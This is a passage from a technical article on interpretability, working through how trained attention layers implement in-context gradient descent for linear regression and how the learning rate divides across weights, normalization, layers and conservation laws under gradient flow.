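and the readout multiplies by K to recover the slope's contribution. In the scalar example, V = 0.25 and C = 0.5, so the slope is 2. The average target is 3 and the query is 1.5 above the average input, which gives 3 + 2 · 1.5 = 6, the right answer.

No weight in this network equals the learning rate of 1/V = 4, and a prompt with more widely spread inputs would have a smaller rate. Doubling the outputs of both heads changes nothing, but doubling only the output of the head that computes C doubles the slope. The step is therefore a multiple of 1/V set by the relative scale of the two heads.

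In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) tested whether training finds such a solution, using a similar construction without a mask on the query token. In each of ten runs, a two-layer network trained with a penalty on large input and output weights learned to output the least-squares answer for prompts of 50 examples. Hagiwara then measured the correlation between 1/V and the factor by which the second LayerNorm multiplied the query token, over 1,000 new prompts.

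The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two runs. In the three runs with the lowest errors it was 0.51, 0.91 and 0.10, so good predictions did not require this use of LayerNorm. Hagiwara acknowledges that the network probably has other ways to reach the answer. The training targets were the least-squares answers, which favours a least-squares solution more than ordinary noisy targets would.

### Normalization before the feed-forward network

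Normalization also changes Dherin and colleagues' learning rate for the feed-forward weights, 1/‖a_0‖², where a_0 is the feed-forward network's input for the query alone. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the underlying identity to pre-norm blocks, in which each token passes through LayerNorm before entering the feed-forward network.

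With a gain of 1 and no offset, the squared length of that token equals its number of entries. In a network with 4,096 entries per token, the rate is therefore 1/4,096 for every query, whatever the network has learned. The gain also makes the rate arbitrary again, because doubling the gain and halving the first feed-forward matrix divides the rate by four without changing the function.

### The scale of the whole residual stream

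A pre-norm network usually also normalizes the final stream, just before the readout. Suppose we multiply all the embeddings by t, along with the output matrices and output biases of every attention layer and feed-forward network. Each block still receives the same normalized tokens, so its output is multiplied by t. The whole stream is then t times as large, and the final normalization removes the factor.

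The only exception is ε, because

√(t² mean(e²) + ε) = t √(mean(e²) + ε/t²)

Multiplying the stream by t is the same as dividing ε by t² in every normalization layer that reads from it. With t = 10, an ε of 10⁻⁵ acts like one of 10⁻⁷, which makes little difference unless the token vectors are very small.

Normalization also restricts how the stream's coordinates can change without changing the model's output. Stretching one coordinate can no longer be offset in the weights that multiply it, because the stretch changes each token's root mean square. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* shows that the whole stream can still be rotated once the gains have been moved into the next layers. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains stay in place, the entries can still be reordered and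 their signs flipped. None of these changes alters the length of a token's vector, so they cannot make a step larger or smaller relative to the stream.

The next layer or the readout receives that relative size. Suppose an attention layer writes −1.5 into the label entry of the query token (3, 0), making it (3, −1.5). After the final normalization, the label entry is −0.63. If the layer writes −3 instead, the normalized entry is −1, so doubling the step makes the prediction only 1.58 times as large. No step can take the normalized entry below −1.41. If the token starts at (30, 0), the original write of −1.5 produces a normalized label entry of only −0.07.

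## What changes when several layers take several steps?

A second attention layer reads what the first one wrote, so it can take another gradient step from the point where the first one ended. Ahn and colleagues prove this for stacks of linear attention layers with skip connections and no normalization. Every layer has the P and Q of their one-layer construction, with its own block A_ℓ in Q. After layer ℓ, the label entry of the query token holds −w_ℓ · x, where w_0 = 0 and

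w_ℓ = w_{ℓ−1} − A_ℓ ∇R(w_{ℓ−1})

R is again the averaged squared loss, so a stack of L layers takes L preconditioned gradient steps, one per layer. *Context Collapse* (2026) states the same correspondence for multi-layer linear transformers with a sparse pattern of weights.

The zeros in P prevent every layer from changing the input entries, so all layers receive the same inputs. The example targets do change, and after layer ℓ they equal y_i − w_ℓ · x_i. The next layer can compute the gradient at w_ℓ from these targets and the inputs alone.

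In the scalar example with a step size of 0.1 in both layers, the first layer moves w from 0 to 0.5 and leaves targets of 1.5 and 3. The gradient on these is −(1.5 · 1 + 3 · 2)/2 = −3.75, so the second layer adds 0.375 to w. The prediction for the query 3 rises from 1.5 after one layer to 2.625 after two.

Scale can still move between the weights inside each layer without changing A_ℓ. With several layers, it is also no longer obvious that the model's behaviour determines each A_ℓ.

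### Exchanging two step sizes

The derivations in this and the next two subsections don't come from a paper. They assume ordinary gradient steps, A_ℓ = η_ℓ I, starting from w = 0. Suppose first that the targets follow y_i = w* · x_i exactly. As with one layer, each step multiplies the remaining error by I − η_ℓ D, with D the inputs' second-moment matrix, so after L layers

w* − w_L = (I − η_L D) ⋯ (I − η_1 D) w*

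The factors contain only D and the identity, so their order doesn't matter. In the scalar example, where D = 2.5, steps of 0.1 and then 0.3 take the prediction from 0 to 1.5 and then to 4.875. With the steps reversed, it goes to 4.5 and then to 4.875.

Noisy targets make no difference. With s = (1/N) Σ_i y_i x_i, two steps always lead to

w_2 = (η_1 + η_2) s − η_1 η_2 D s

which is the same when η_1 and η_2 trade places. If the readout is fixed, behaviour determines the sum and the product of the two step sizes, and so the two numbers, but not which layer has which. Five layers with different step sizes have 120 possible arrangements, all with the same predictions. Unlike the rescalings within a layer, these arrangements are isolated from one another. No gradual change of η_1 and η_2 leads from one order to the other without changing the function on the way.

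Ahn and colleagues prove a related result for matrices. If every A_ℓ is a multiple of the inverse input covariance, swapping two layers' matrices leaves the training loss unchanged. Their proof shows that the two layers' maps commute on every prompt, so individual predictions stay the same too. When they trained three-layer networks on prompts of 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs, all three matrices approached multiples of the inverse covariance, and the loss fell almost to zero.

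With other matrices, the result can depend on the order in which they are applied. Let A_1 = diag(0.5, 0), which updates only the first weight, and A_2 = diag(0, 0.5), which updates only the second, and let the prompt have D = [1 0.5; 0.5 1] and s = (1, 0). Applying A_1 first gives w = (0.5, −0.125). Applying A_2 first gives w = (0.5, 0), because the second weight's gradient is zero until the first weight changes.

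For scalar steps, finding the order of the steps requires looking at the activations between the layers, and the result depends on how they are read. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, a 2023 paper, obtains a prediction from every layer of a trained transformer by retraining the readout on that layer's activations, and finds that predictions improve from layer to layer. In the linear networks here, a retrained readout would hide the order. After one layer, the label entry is a multiple of s · x, and the new readout would rescale it to the best multiple whether the layer's step was 0.1 or 0.3. The original readout, applied to the same activations, gives 1.5 for a step of 0.1 and 4.5 for a step of 0.3.

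### Trading step sizes against the readout

Now let training change the readout as well, so that the network predicts c w_2 · x for some number c. (The usual readout of −1 corresponds to c = 1.) The prediction is

ŷ = c(η_1 + η_2) s · x − c η_1 η_2 sᵀDx

Doubling all the inputs, including the query, multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so varying the inputs separates the two terms. Behaviour therefore determines c(η_1 + η_2) and c η_1 η_2, which gives two conditions on the three numbers c, η_1 and η_2 and leaves one free.

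Take two steps of 0.5 with c = 1, for which the two combinations are 1 and 0.25. With c = 0.8, the step sizes must add up to 1.25 and multiply to 0.3125, so they are about 0.905 and 0.345. In the scalar example, the networks compute the following:

| Quantity | Steps 0.5, 0.5 and c = 1 | Steps 0.905, 0.345 and c = 0.8 | Steps 0.345, 0.905 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w after layer 1 | 2.5 | 4.523 | 1.727 |
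| w after layer 2 | 1.875 | 2.344 | 2.344 |
| c times w | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Prediction for the query 3 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.625 |

The three networks agree on every other prompt too. Making the readout 20% smaller raises one step size by 81% and lowers the other by 31%. With c = 0.5, the step sizes would be about 1.707 and 0.293. As c approaches zero, the smaller step size approaches 0.25 and the larger grows without limit.

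The two step sizes are the solutions of a quadratic equation. For positive c, these solutions are real only up to a maximum value of c, which is 1 in this example. The step sizes are equal at that maximum, and no pair of real step sizes can compensate for a larger readout.

The relation between the readout and the step sizes is more complicated with two layers than with one, but there is just as much freedom. With L layers, the prediction has L coefficients, while the weights supply L + 1 numbers (the L step sizes and c), so one of those numbers can always be chosen freely.

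### Running the same layer twice

Some networks apply a single layer repeatedly. If both steps use the same η, the prediction becomes

ŷ = 2cη s · x − cη² sᵀDx

Dividing the second coefficient by the first cancels c and leaves η/2. In the example, the coefficients are 1 and 0.25, so η must be 0.5 and c must be 1. Reusing the layer therefore makes the learning rate identifiable even with a free readout.

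This result depends on knowing that the network reuses the same layer, since two separate layers could produce the same predictions with unequal steps. It also requires a fixed embedding, because if the embedding multiplies the inputs by a, the network's predictions determine only the product ηa². This happens for the same reason that the learning rate depends on the units of the inputs.

Repeating the step also changes which step size works best. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer to take one step and then applied it many times. Its predictions quickly diverged, as did those of gradient descent with the learning rate that was best for a single step. When they multiplied both updates by 0.75, the loss decreased steadily over 50 steps.

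The error formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that on some prompt, η times an eigenvalue of D is 2.1. One step multiplies the error along that eigenvector by −1.1, which increases its size by only 10%, but 50 steps make it 117 times as large. With the factor of 0.75, each step multiplies the error by −0.575, so it shrinks.

### Rescaling between layers without skip connections

The residual stream also limits how scale can move from one layer to the next. We can see this by removing the skip connections. A linear attention layer then replaces each token e with e′ = U_1 S M_1 e, where S is the sum of e_i e_iᵀ. The next layer applies the same operation to the new tokens e′, using U_2 and M_2.

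Multiplying U_1 by t makes all the new tokens t times as large. In the second layer, each score contains two tokens, so the scores grow by a factor of t², and the values grow by a factor of t. Dividing M_2 by t² and U_2 by t undoes both changes.

For instance, suppose the tokens are 1 and 2 and all four matrices equal 1. Then S = 5, and the first layer turns the tokens into 5 and 10. Their squares add up to 125, so the second layer returns 625 and 1,250. If we double U_1, the intermediate tokens become 10 and 20, and their squares add up to 500. If we also set M_2 = 1/4 and U_2 = 1/2, the second layer again returns 625 and 1,250.

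This rescaling restores the second layer's scores and values separately, so it also works in the softmax stacks of Konda's theorem.

Linear attention allows more. Henry and colleagues classify the changes that preserve the function of a deep linear attention network with one head per layer and no skip connections. For almost all weights, they find three kinds:

- an invertible matrix G applied to a layer's queries and compensated in its keys
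- an invertible matrix applied to a layer's output and compensated in the next layer, of which the factor t is the simplest case
- scalar factors for the layers' score matrices and the combined value map, chosen so that their effects on the final output cancel

The theorem requires at least three tokens and a nonzero combined value map L. Every effective score matrix must have rank at least two, and only the first may be antisymmetric. To recover the separate layers up to these changes, Henry and colleagues further assume that all the hidden widths are equal, that the input and output are at least that wide, and that L has the highest rank this width allows.

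The scalar factors compound with depth because each layer is cubic in its input. In a three-layer network, doubling the first effective score matrix doubles the first layer's output, which multiplies the second layer's output by 8 and the third's by 512. Dividing L by 512 compensates. The divisor is 8 if the second matrix is doubled instead, and 2 if the third is.

The scalar factors are a tiny part of the total freedom to change the weights without changing the function. Suppose a network has three layers, and its queries, keys, values and tokens each have 64 entries. If each layer's value and output matrices are counted as one matrix, the network has 36,864 weights. Henry and colleagues' formula gives 16,381 dimensions for the set of functions the network can represent. That leaves 20,483 redundant directions, of which 12,288 come from the queries and keys, 8,192 from changes of coordinates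 between layers and 3 from the scalar factors.

The constructions above need skip connections to take a second gradient step. Each layer's output is zero in the input entries, so adding it to the token leaves the inputs unchanged. If the output replaced the token instead, the second layer's keys and queries would be zero.

### What a skip connection blocks

With a skip connection, the first layer produces e′ = e + U_1 S M_1 e. Multiplying U_1 by t now scales only the second term, because the skip connection carries e forward without applying any weights. In the numerical example, doubling U_1 changes the intermediate tokens from 6 and 12 to 11 and 22, a factor of 11/6. If both input tokens are 1 instead, the intermediate tokens go from 3 to 5, a factor of 5/3. The second layer's weights are the same for both prompts, so they can't undo both changes.

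In regression, doubling η_1 therefore changes the targets left for the second layer. In the scalar example with steps of 0.1, they fall from 1.5 and 3 to 1 and 2. Changing the second step to −0.05 would restore the original prediction of 2.625 for this prompt, but not for every prompt. With two copies of the example (1, 2), the original network predicts 1.14 and the altered one 0.96.

Henry and colleagues write that skip connections break the scaling symmetry. They believe, but do not prove, that the effective score matrices and L are then unique for almost all weights. This can't be entirely right for linear attention, because a skip connection blocks only the rescaling between layers, and scale can still move between U and M within a layer. Even if some form of uniqueness held after correcting for s, layers that take scalar gradient steps would be an exception, since one can swap their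 step sizes.

Scale can still pass between layers through token entries that are zero until the first layer writes to them. The skip connection contributes nothing to these entries, so doubling what the first layer writes doubles the whole entry, and the layers that read it can compensate. The regression tokens have no such entries, but the wide tokens of a language model may have some.

A trainable embedding also allows a rescaling that affects all layers together. If the embedding makes every token t times as large, dividing each layer's product of U and M by t² and the readout by t preserves the function. This changes all the step sizes by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

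### Layers that also change the inputs

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several linear layers usually beat the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they call GD++ matched the networks much better. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step on the targets and also transforms every input:

x_j ← (I − γD) x_j

They use the sum over examples instead of the average D, so their γ is smaller by a factor of N. One attention head can update both the inputs and the errors. In their construction, the value matrix passes on both, and the output matrix multiplies the inputs by −γ and the errors by η/N.

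The transformation evens out the inputs. An eigenvalue λ of D becomes λ(1 − γλ)², so with γ = 0.15, eigenvalues of 1 and 4 become about 0.72 and 0.64. With the best single learning rate for each set of inputs, one step leaves 60% of the error in each direction on the original inputs and about 6% on the transformed inputs. Ahn and colleagues find this algorithm at critical points of the training loss, though they do not prove that these points are the best solutions.

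Repeating the transformation makes GD++ much faster than gradient descent. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proves that, for suitable values of η and γ, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, plus the double logarithm of the desired precision. Second-order methods like Newton's typically have such rates.

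They also show how η and γ depend on the weights. In a layer that treats all input entries alike, each GD++ head has three relevant numbers: p_x and p_y on the output–value side, for inputs and targets, and q_x on the query–key side. The layer's behaviour depends only on two sums over its heads:

Σ p_x q_x for the inputs, and Σ p_y q_x for the targets

The input sum sets γ and the target sum sets η, apart from signs and the factor N. With one head, doubling q_x doubles both. Halving only p_y would then restore η but leave γ twice as large as before, so the whole output–value side must be halved to restore both. The ratio of γ to η therefore depends only on p_x/p_y, which doesn't change when scale is moved between U and M.

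The input transformation also makes the order of the steps visible. By the same derivation as before, two GD++ layers leave the following fraction of the error in a direction with eigenvalue λ:

(1 − η_1 λ)(1 − η_2 λ(1 − γ_1 λ)²)

The second layer's γ doesn't appear in the prediction because no later layer uses the inputs it transforms. The order of the steps now matters. In the scalar example with γ_1 = 0.2, the prediction is 2.34 with steps of 0.1 and then 0.3, but 4.59 with the steps reversed. For almost all values, it is also no longer possible to vary the readout continuously and offset the change with the other parameters. The prediction now has four coefficients to determine c, η_1, η_2 and γ_1, although more than one isolated solution may remain.

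This may help explain a pattern in Ahn and colleagues' trained networks. When the layers could transform the inputs, the matrices A_ℓ grew from the first layer to the third. The trend was weaker when the inputs stayed fixed, which makes sense if the order of the steps then has no effect on the loss. Ahn and colleagues suggest that later layers can take larger steps because their inputs are better conditioned, with eigenvalues closer together. Another likely reason is that the transformation shrinks the inputs. In the scalar example with γ_1 = 0.2, the inputs are half their original size at the second layer, so that layer needs four times the step size to remove the same fraction of the error.

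In more general layers, the size of a step can also depend on the prompt and on what earlier layers have done. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear transformer still maintains a linear model of the prompt, but the model's coefficients can depend on the prompt in complicated ways. If the queries also use the label entry, a layer can multiply all the targets by a factor that depends on the sum of their squares. It can also mix targets into the inputs, which carries information about one gradient into later steps, much as momentum does in ordinary training. Both abilities helped on prompts with different noise levels, where GD++ did not adjust for the differences in noise.

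### Five layers with separate weights

Von Oswald and colleagues tested both repeated and separate layers. A network that applied one layer twice matched GD++ with a single η and a single γ. After they corrected the scale as in the one-layer case, they could average its weights with those of the GD++ construction without losing accuracy. This also worked for a layer applied ten times.

A network with five separate layers matched GD++ only when η and γ were tuned separately for each layer, ten numbers in all. The match was almost perfect on prompts like those in training, where the loss was close to zero, but worse far from the training range. The five-layer network also outperformed the one that repeated a single layer ten times, so separate step sizes helped more than doubling the number of steps.

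The trained networks could match the construction's predictions without matching its weights. For most of the networks with separate layers, averaging the trained weights with the construction's raised the loss, even after the scale correction. Averaging worked only for some random starting points. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scalings that influence each other across layers, and leave a better correction to future work.

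The cause may be that different sets of step sizes can give the same or nearly the same predictions. Plain gradient steps show why averaging would then fail. In the scalar example, a network that takes a step of 0.1 and then one of 0.3 predicts 4.875, as does a network that takes them in the reverse order, but averaging the two networks gives two steps of 0.2, which predict 4.5. An exact rescaling between layers is probably not the cause, because these networks have skip connections and their tokens have no spare entries.

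## Where does the scale end up in trained networks, and why?

A layer's predictions determine A but not how A's scale divides between U and M, though training still ends at one particular division. Von Oswald and colleagues had to deal with this when they compared a trained layer's weights with their construction.

### The one-layer experiment

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with ten examples each, to predict the target of one further input. Each input x had ten entries, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its target was w · x, without noise, for a weight vector w with standard normal entries. The researchers drew 2,048 new tasks for every training step, so no task was repeated.

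They compared the layer with one gradient step from W_0 = 0. They chose η by a line search, trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest average loss over 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, they measured how far apart the two predictions were and compared their sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the query. For a linear predictor, the sensitivity is its weight vector, so this comparison shows what each method has in effect learned from the prompt. The losses were identical, and the weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

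By the same calculation as for normal inputs, the best single step on these tasks leaves 49.5% of the expected squared error, so the two methods did not agree merely because both had solved the tasks. Some agreement was still to be expected. Reordering the input entries or flipping their signs doesn't change the distribution of tasks, so the best A must be a multiple of the identity, and any layer that reaches the minimum of its training loss takes the tuned gradient step. The experiment mainly shows that training reaches this minimum, which was not guaranteed because the loss is not convex in the attention weights. Some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped.

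The trained layer and gradient descent still agreed outside the training range. When von Oswald and colleagues enlarged the inputs, both got worse at the same rate, because both had a step size suited to smaller inputs. A layer trained on a fixed set of only 128 tasks did not match gradient descent, but with several thousand tasks the match was again almost perfect.

### Averaging the trained weights with the construction

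Similar predictions could still come from different computations, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. They first moved the scale of the trained M into U using the factor β, M's average diagonal entry. Then they averaged the rescaled products with those of the construction and used the averages as the weights of a new layer. This layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers.

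The scalar example shows why the correction is necessary. Ignoring signs, the construction has an output–value factor of 0.05 and a query–key factor of 1. If training instead ends with both factors at 0.2236, their product is still 0.05.

| Layer | Output–value factor | Query–key factor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Trained | 0.2236 | 0.2236 | 1.5 |
| Average without correction | 0.1368 | 0.6118 | 2.51 |
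| Average after correction with β = 0.2236 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.5 |

If both trained factors were negative, the uncorrected average would predict −1.01. β is also negative in that case, so the correction fixes the signs as well.

The test does not require a very accurate β. If the corrected M were 10% too large and U correspondingly too small, the step size of the average would be off by only 0.2%, and if the error were a factor of two, by 12.5%. The test is better at detecting a wrong pattern in the matrices than a small error in their scale.

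Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the products M and U, not the individual weight matrices, so their result also doesn't show how the trained layer divides M between queries and keys. Averaging the individual matrices could fail even for two layers with the same M. For example, negating both W_Q and W_K in the construction leaves M unchanged, but the average of the original and negated query matrices is zero.

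How much does the test add to the comparison of predictions? If two such layers agree on every possible prompt and M has rank two or more on the inputs, their relevant weights must already agree up to the exchange factor s, much as in Henry and colleagues' theorem. The averaging test is therefore evidence that the agreement on sampled tasks extends to prompts that nobody sampled. (In most of their deeper networks with separate layers, the same correction was not enough.)

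### Applying the trained layer repeatedly

In a third test, described in the previous section, the trained layer and gradient descent behaved alike over many repeated steps, with or without the damping factor of 0.75. Unlike an exchange of scale between U and M, this factor changes A. The similar behaviour at several damping strengths supports the claim that the two step sizes were the same before damping.

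The test also depends on weights that training leaves at their starting values because they don't affect the prediction of a single pass. These are the rows of W_O that write to the inputs and the column of W_Q that reads the label. They matter on a second pass, because the query's label entry is no longer zero and the first pass may have changed the input entries.

Von Oswald and colleagues started from very small weights, with a listed standard deviation of 0.002, and used no regularization, so the unused weights stayed close to zero, as the construction requires. A layer that started from larger weights could make the same one-step predictions and still behave differently when applied repeatedly. This test therefore succeeded partly because of the initialization.

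### What gradient flow keeps constant

The starting weights also influence how the step size divides between factors. Suppose a loss depends on two numbers, u and v, only through their product p = uv. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously:

du/dt = −v L′(p) and dv/dt = −u L′(p)

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v gives

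d(u²)/dt = −2uv L′(p) = d(v²)/dt

u² and v² change at the same rate, so u² − v² keeps its starting value throughout training. A quantity that stays constant during training for every dataset and every starting point is called a conservation law.

The reason is geometric. Rescaling moves the weights in the direction (u, −v), along which the loss is constant. The gradient, (v, u) L′(p), is perpendicular to that direction, so gradient flow changes the product without moving the weights in the rescaling direction.

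The law determines where training ends. If the best product is 1, training that starts at u = 0.1 and v = 0.05 ends at u = 1.002 and v = 0.998. One factor started at twice the other, but the difference of their squares was only 0.0075, which is negligible once both are near 1. Training that starts at u = 2 and v = 0.1 ends at u = 2.056 and v = 0.486. Both trained networks compute the same function, but only the one that started small is nearly balanced.

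In the scalar example with all four factors, the squares of o, v, k and q change at the same rate. From a very small start with equal signs, each factor ends at the fourth root of 0.05, or about 0.473. Their product is exactly η/N, but no single weight is close to that value. A trainable embedding factor a that multiplies the inputs enters the prediction twice, so its square grows twice as fast as the squares of the other factors. If a also starts small, it ends up √2 times as large as the others.

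### Balance between queries and keys

The matrix version follows in the same way. Let J be the gradient of the loss with respect to M = W_Kᵀ W_Q. Then

dW_Q/dt = −W_K J and dW_K/dt = −W_Q Jᵀ

and therefore

d(W_Q W_Qᵀ)/dt = −W_K J W_Qᵀ − W_Q Jᵀ W_Kᵀ = d(W_K W_Kᵀ)/dt

So the whole matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ stays constant. This holds whenever the loss depends on W_Q and W_K only through M, so it also holds for softmax attention. By the same argument, W_V W_Vᵀ − W_Oᵀ W_O stays constant.

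If the query and key matrices both start near zero, W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ remain nearly equal. W_Q and W_K then have nearly the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the singular values of each are close to the square roots of M's singular values. In the one-layer experiment, an 11×11 matrix starting with entries of size 0.002 has an initial squared norm of about 0.0005. Under gradient flow, the squared norms of the trained query and key matrices could differ by at most about that much.

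The match between rescalings and conservation laws is incomplete. For the linear network with two 2×2 matrices mentioned earlier, Nguyen and Montúfar find only three independent conservation laws for the four function-preserving changes. The rotation has no law of its own. Rotating queries and keys together leaves both norms unchanged, and a conservation law would require the direction in which the rotation moves the weights to be the gradient of some function, which it is not. For a head with 64 query entries, the constant matrix contains 2,080 independent numbers, but there are 4,096 independent ways to change the weights without changing the function. The other 2,016 are rotations, and conservation laws do not determine where training ends among them.

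Nguyen and Montúfar prove that independent conservation laws always come with independent changes that preserve the loss, but that the converse fails. They also use their framework to derive complete sets of conservation laws for multi-head and grouped-query attention.

In grouped-query attention, sharing changes what balance means. Since one key matrix receives gradients from every head in its group, the quantity that stays constant is

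Σ_h W_{Q,h} W_{Q,h}ᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

where h runs over the heads in the group. If four heads share a key matrix and their query matrices have similar norms, a near-zero start leads to a key matrix with twice the norm of each query matrix. That factor of two comes from the architecture, and has nothing to do with how large a step the heads take.

Rotary position encoding leaves fewer conservation laws because it allows fewer rescalings. For each rotated pair of entries, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of the pair's query weights and key weights. A head with 64 entries has 32 such laws.

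### A case with an exact solution

In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) calculate the exact weights a linear attention layer reaches in training. They train U and M directly instead of the four separate matrices. The inputs are normal with covariance Λ, the task weights are standard normal, and the targets have no noise. Each prompt has N examples, and the layer divides its sum by N.

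At the start, the bottom-right entry of U is σ, and the block of M that acts on the inputs is σ times a positive semidefinite matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1. All other entries are zero. Define

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

where tr(Λ) is the sum of Λ's diagonal entries. If σ is small enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches a minimum of the average loss over all tasks, with the limits

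M* = [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(−1/4) · [Γ⁻¹ 0; 0 0]

U* = [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/4) · [0 0; 0 1]

The powers cancel in the product, so the step matrix is A = Γ⁻¹, the same preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues obtained by minimizing the loss directly.

The norms of the two limits agree. U* has one nonzero entry, so its norm is [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/4). The Frobenius norm of Γ⁻¹ is [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/2), and multiplying it by the factor in front gives

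[tr(Γ⁻²)]^(−1/4) · [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/2) = [tr(Γ⁻²)]^(1/4)

For 20 examples, nine input entries and Λ = I, Γ is 1.5 times the identity, so the learning rate is 2/3, as before. The trace of Γ⁻² is 9 · 4/9 = 4. The entry of U is the fourth root of this trace, √2 ≈ 1.414, and each of the nine diagonal entries of M is 0.471. The balanced matrices have equal norms, but the entry of U is three times as large as each diagonal entry of M.

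The norms are equal because of how the weights are initialized. Zhang and colleagues show that the squared entry of U minus the squared norm of M stays constant, and their starting weights make it zero. They need this balance in the proof to keep the entry of U away from zero, where M would receive no gradient. The bound on σ (σ < 2/3 in the example) ensures that the starting loss is below the loss of a layer with U = 0. Because gradient flow never increases the loss, the entry can't reach zero.

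Zhang and colleagues leave convergence from other starting points open. But if the flow reaches the same predictor, the conservation law gives the split. Let c be the starting value of u² − ‖M‖², where u is the entry of U. The product of the norms must end at ‖Γ⁻¹‖, so

u² = (c + √(c² + 4‖Γ⁻¹‖²))/2

In the example, ‖Γ⁻¹‖ = 2. If training started with u = 2 and an M of norm 0.1, it would end with 2.195 in U and 0.304 on the diagonal of M. The learning rate would still be 2/3.

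The norms remain equal when the input covariance varies from prompt to prompt, a case Zhang and colleagues also analyze. Suppose the variance of each input entry is drawn anew for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long prompts, the best step matrix A is then I/3. With nine input entries, training would put 1 in U and 1/3 on the diagonal of M. On average, the layer predicts only a third of the right answer. This error comes from A itself, so splitting A differently between U and M would not correct it.

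### Merged and separate matrices

Training U and M directly makes the mathematics easier, but real attention layers have separate matrices, which changes the balanced split. In the same example, with a learning rate of 2/3 and nine input entries, suppose gradient flow starts near zero and ends with the construction's pattern of zeros.

If U and M are trained directly, their norms become equal, so u = 3m, where m is a diagonal entry of M. If all four matrices are separate, their norms are equal. W_Q and W_K each have squared norm 9m, and W_O and W_V each have squared norm u, so u = 9m. In an intermediate case, with separate query, key and value matrices and a fixed readout, u² = 9m.

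| Matrices trained | Entry of U, u | Diagonal entry of M, m | Learning rate u · m |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and M | 1.414 | 0.471 | 2/3 |
| W_V, W_K and W_Q | 1.817 | 0.367 | 2/3 |
| W_O, W_V, W_K and W_Q | 2.449 | 0.272 | 2/3 |

The three layers make identical predictions, but someone who compared only their output–value products might conclude that the last layer learns 73% faster from its prompt than the first.

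*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the intermediate design. It initializes the query and key matrices at α times the identity and the value matrix at α√q times the identity, where q is the number of directions in which the tasks vary. The factor √q satisfies a conservation law used in the analysis. One value entry has to balance q query entries, so its square must be q times as large as the square of each query entry.

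Separate matrices also change the course of training. In the early phase, when the prediction is still close to zero, a diagonal entry m_i of a merged M grows at a rate proportional to u · s_i, where s_i measures how strongly the tasks depend on direction i. All directions therefore grow in fixed proportions. With separate matrices and equal query and key entries, each entry q_i grows at a rate proportional to u · s_i · q_i. Because this rate also depends on the entry's current size, the ratio between stronger and weaker directions increases. If s is twice as large in one direction as in another, the stronger query entry grows 100-fold in the time the weaker one grows 10-fold. The corresponding entries of M, which are products of query and key entries, grow 10,000-fold and 100-fold.

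This agrees with the two phases in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. When the tasks come from two groups that share some directions, the layer first learns the shared directions and then quickly learns the rest. The shared directions have twice the average task variance of the others, so they should grow first. The value entry is already large when the others begin to grow, which speeds them up. The final predictor is the same as if all directions had grown together.

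The number of factors affects how long training appears to stall. If every factor starts at a small value ε, each factor's gradient is proportional to the product of the others. Halving ε lengthens the stall by a fixed amount with two factors, doubles it with three and quadruples it with four. This may contribute to the long plateaus in von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer runs, which had four matrices and small initial weights. However, they used the Adam optimizer, which partly compensates for small gradients, and the plateaus disappeared when they added a second head.

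### Where softmax leaves the balance

In linear attention, training preserves a balance between U and M, as well as a balance within each of these products. Softmax removes both the balance between U and M and the ability to exchange scale between them, but training still preserves the balance within each product.

He and colleagues' two-head softmax layer was far from balanced, with a score scale of about 0.13 and a value scale of about 3.5. With five input entries, M has a norm of 0.28, so the value side is more than twelve times as large. If the norms were balanced, the same learning rate would give a score scale of 0.45 and a value scale of 1.00. The balanced layer's approximate loss is higher by about 0.019, because larger scores increase the higher-order terms of softmax. Moving scale from M to U can therefore lower the loss, which it never does in linear attention.

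### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, and unlike the loss itself, it distinguishes between points on an orbit. For a fixed product p = uv,

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|p|

which is smallest when |u| = |v|. For matrices, the penalty on W_Q and W_K is smallest when they are balanced in the same sense as above.

Weight decay also makes the network forget an unbalanced start. With a penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²), gradient flow gives

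d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

so the difference shrinks exponentially. The gradient of the original loss adds equal amounts to both squares, while the decay removes a fixed proportion of each and so takes more from the larger one.

Even a weak penalty can determine the split if the loss barely depends on the split. In He and colleagues' layer, the balanced split has a much smaller total squared norm than the trained one. If U and M were the trained matrices, a λ of 0.002 would be enough to give the balanced layer a lower sum of prediction loss and penalty, despite its higher prediction loss.

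The penalty also changes the predictor slightly, by making the layer's step somewhat smaller than the best one. If the loss is ½(p − p*)² and p* is larger than λ, the minimum with weight decay is at p = p* − λ.

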